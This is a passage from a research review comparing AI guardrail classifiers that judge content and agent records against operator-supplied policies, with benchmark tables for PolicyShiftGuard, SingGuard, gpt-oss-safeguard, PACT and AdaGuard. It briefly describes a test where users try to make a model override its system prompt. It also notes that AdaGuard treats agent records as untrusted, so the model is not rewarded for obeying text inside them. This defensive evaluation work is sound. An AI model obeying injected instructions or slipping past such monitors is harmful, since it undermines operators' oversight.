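where $m$ is the required gap. As an invented example, suppose $m = 1$ and the scores are 5.0 and 4.6. The gap is 0.4, so the penalty is 0.6. A model that ignores the policy gives both prompts the same score and gets the full penalty of 1, however confident it is. The subtraction cancels the trained default and leaves only the shift that the policy causes, which is the quantity that contrastive decoding amplifies at run time. Other parts of the training objective make sure that each verdict is also correct by itself.

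The next table shows accuracy and the paired score, which requires correct verdicts under both policies. The 12 held-out policies did not appear in training.

| Model | Familiar policies: accuracy | Familiar policies: paired | Held-out policies: accuracy | Held-out policies: paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.0 | 2.0 | 51.7 | 2.7 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-3B | 86.6 | 79.0 | 61.1 | 50.5 |
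| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.5 | 9.5 | 50.7 | 0.0 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 86.3 | 73.8 | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6 | 42.7 | 68.9 | 48.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.1 | 45.4 | 78.3 | 55.9 |

PolicyShiftGuard did far better than its base models, the two Qwen models in the table. But the 7B version's accuracy was 16 points lower on the held-out policies than on the others, and its F1 fell from 86.8 to 67.0. GPT-5.4 and Gemini did slightly better on the held-out policies, so those policies weren't harder, and the drop must come mainly from unfamiliarity.

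Song and colleagues found that the second stage raised the 7B model's average F1 only when it included the pair penalty. F1 was 72.9 after the first stage and rose to 76.9 with the penalty, but fell to 59.2 without it. On held-out policies, the second stage helped the 7B model but not the 3B model. The 7B model's paired score rose from 57.5 to 70.4, though it did somewhat worse on familiar policies, while the 3B model's score fell from 52.2 to 50.5.

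### Edited rules and recomputed labels

*SingGuard* (2026), from Ant Group's AI Security Lab, trains a guardrail for text and images on a much larger collection, part of which uses altered rules. The researchers widen or narrow an existing rule, add an exemption, or change what evidence it requires, then relabel the example under the edited rule. The label may change from safe to unsafe, change from unsafe to safe, or stay the same.

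The unchanged examples matter because, if every edit reversed the label, a model could learn to reverse its default whenever a policy looked unusual, regardless of what the policy required. The training data also include single rules, partial policies, paraphrases, and new rules from outside the usual safety categories, such as a ban on certain behaviour in sport.

On tests where the active rules change, SingGuard's accuracy was 74.2%, compared with 64.7% for the general model Qwen3-VL-8B. This improvement is smaller than PolicyShiftGuard's on its own test, though the two tests use different material. Song and colleagues use a program to derive each label from recorded facts, whereas *SingGuard* uses language models to write the new rules and check the labels. A mistake those models share could therefore enter both the training data and the test.

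### Reasoning from a supplied policy

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models that read a developer's policy, reason about a text and then label it. They follow the approach of Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its labels matched those of human experts under a policy.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which the prompt contains several policies. A model gets credit for a text only if it labels the text correctly under all of them.

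| Model | All labels correct |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% |

The training helped a good deal here, and it raised F1 by 2.5 to 4.2 points on two older moderation datasets. OpenAI also says that reasoning helps the models generalise to newly written policies, but it gives no separate results for policies not seen in training. For complex risks, OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better.

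The training also didn't make the models generally better at obeying the operator. In one test, the system prompt forbade a phrase and the user tried to get the model to produce it. The larger safeguard model resisted 81% of the time, compared with 91% for the model it started from. OpenAI found that the safeguard models tended to do worse on such tests and doesn't know why.

PACT, from *Beyond Static Alignment* (Si, Sun and colleagues, 2026), trains a chat model to write out its steps in handling a request. The model first checks the request against a fixed policy that no operator can override, which covers critical risks such as terrorism. If the request passes, the model identifies its category under the operator's policy, looks up the required action, and responds. This builds the distinction between a developer's hard limits and an operator's choices into the training.

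Si and colleagues tested PACT on 5,361 requests in five risk categories absent from its training data. They randomly assigned each request a policy that required the model either to answer or to guide the user toward something constructive. PACT's average CoSA-Score was 0.557, compared with 0.234 for a version trained without the written steps and 0.425 for gpt-oss-20b. But PACT outscored gpt-oss-20b only on requests it was supposed to answer, by 0.885 to 0.541. When the policy called for guidance, PACT scored 0.228 and gpt-oss-20b scored 0.309. The training seems to have taught PACT to follow permissive policies better than restrictive ones.

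Unlike in PACT, reasoning lowered performance in PolicyShiftGuard. After the first stage of training, the 7B model's average F1 was 64.0 with written reasoning and 72.9 without it. The difference between the two papers may be partly because PACT's steps include looking up an action in the policy, while PolicyShiftGuard's reasoning was free-form.

*SingGuard* trains a model that gives an initial verdict before it reasons, and the reasoning may then simply justify that verdict. Training therefore leaves the initial verdict out of the reinforcement-learning update and rewards the final answer, so that the model can still correct itself.

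### Familiar and unfamiliar policies

A guardrail that scores well on familiar policies may have learned to read policies in general, or it may have learned a large family of policies and how to recognise which one it has been given. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, provide some of the best evidence for distinguishing the two, because they tested guardrails on each other's material.

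AdaGuard checks records of what AI agents did against policies of up to 100 rules and lists the rules they broke. Some of its 10,939 training examples change only the policy, and others change only the record, for example so that an agent refuses a request instead of carrying it out. A third kind reorders or renames the rules, or adds relevant rules that the agent didn't break, none of which changes what the agent did wrong. The model receives the policy as a trusted instruction and the record as untrusted evidence, so the training doesn't reward it for obeying text inside the record.

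The table shows accuracy on AdaGuard's own test and on DynaBench, the test Hoover and colleagues built for DynaGuard. About half the examples in each test are violations, so guessing would score around 50%.

| Model | AdaGuard's test | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard-0.6B | 82.6% | 51.4% |
| AdaGuard-4B | 89.3% | 71.8% |
| AdaGuard-8B | 89.5% | 76.8% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.1% | 83.1% |

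AdaGuard-8B and DynaGuard-8B each scored much higher on their own test than on the other's. DynaGuard's result fits the earlier evidence that it often still labels a text unsafe after the relevant rule is removed. GPT-5.2 scored lower on AdaGuard's test than on DynaBench, so training on similar examples must account for much of AdaGuard's higher score on its own test. The models also judge different material in the two tests, agent records in AdaGuard's and conversations in DynaBench. Feng and colleagues accordingly say that their results don't establish transfer to completely new kinds of policies.

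The smallest AdaGuard model is the clearest case of a guardrail learning only the family of policies it was trained on. It scored 82.6% on AdaGuard's own test but barely beat guessing on DynaBench. The 4B and 8B models scored almost the same on AdaGuard's test but were five points apart on DynaBench. Similarly, PolicyShiftGuard's two sizes were equally accurate on familiar policies but nine points apart on held-out ones. A high score on familiar policies is therefore weak evidence that a guardrail can apply a new one, especially if the guardrail is small.

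Larger models do seem to learn something more general. PolicyShiftGuard-7B scored 61.7, compared with 48.7 for its base model, on the five policies from Piao and colleagues, a different group that had produced them by a different method. CoSAlign's nearly equal gains on seen and unseen configs also suggest more general learning.

However, many of the held-out policies are only partly new. PolicyShiftGuard's held-out policies cover the same seven kinds of risk as its training policies and depend on the same recorded facts about images. CoSAlign's unseen configs concern new risks but are still lists of what the model may discuss. PACT's new categories follow the same steps of classifying a request and then looking up an action. A model could handle all of these by recombining parts it knows, which would be enough for many operators but might not be for one with a truly unusual rule.

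For such an operator, a strong general model may be the better choice. Gemini 3 Flash was more accurate than PolicyShiftGuard-7B on the held-out policies, and GPT-5.2 was more accurate than AdaGuard-8B on DynaBench, though neither general model had specialised training. But Gemini was slower, taking about 6 seconds per image, while PolicyShiftGuard took about a sixth of a second.
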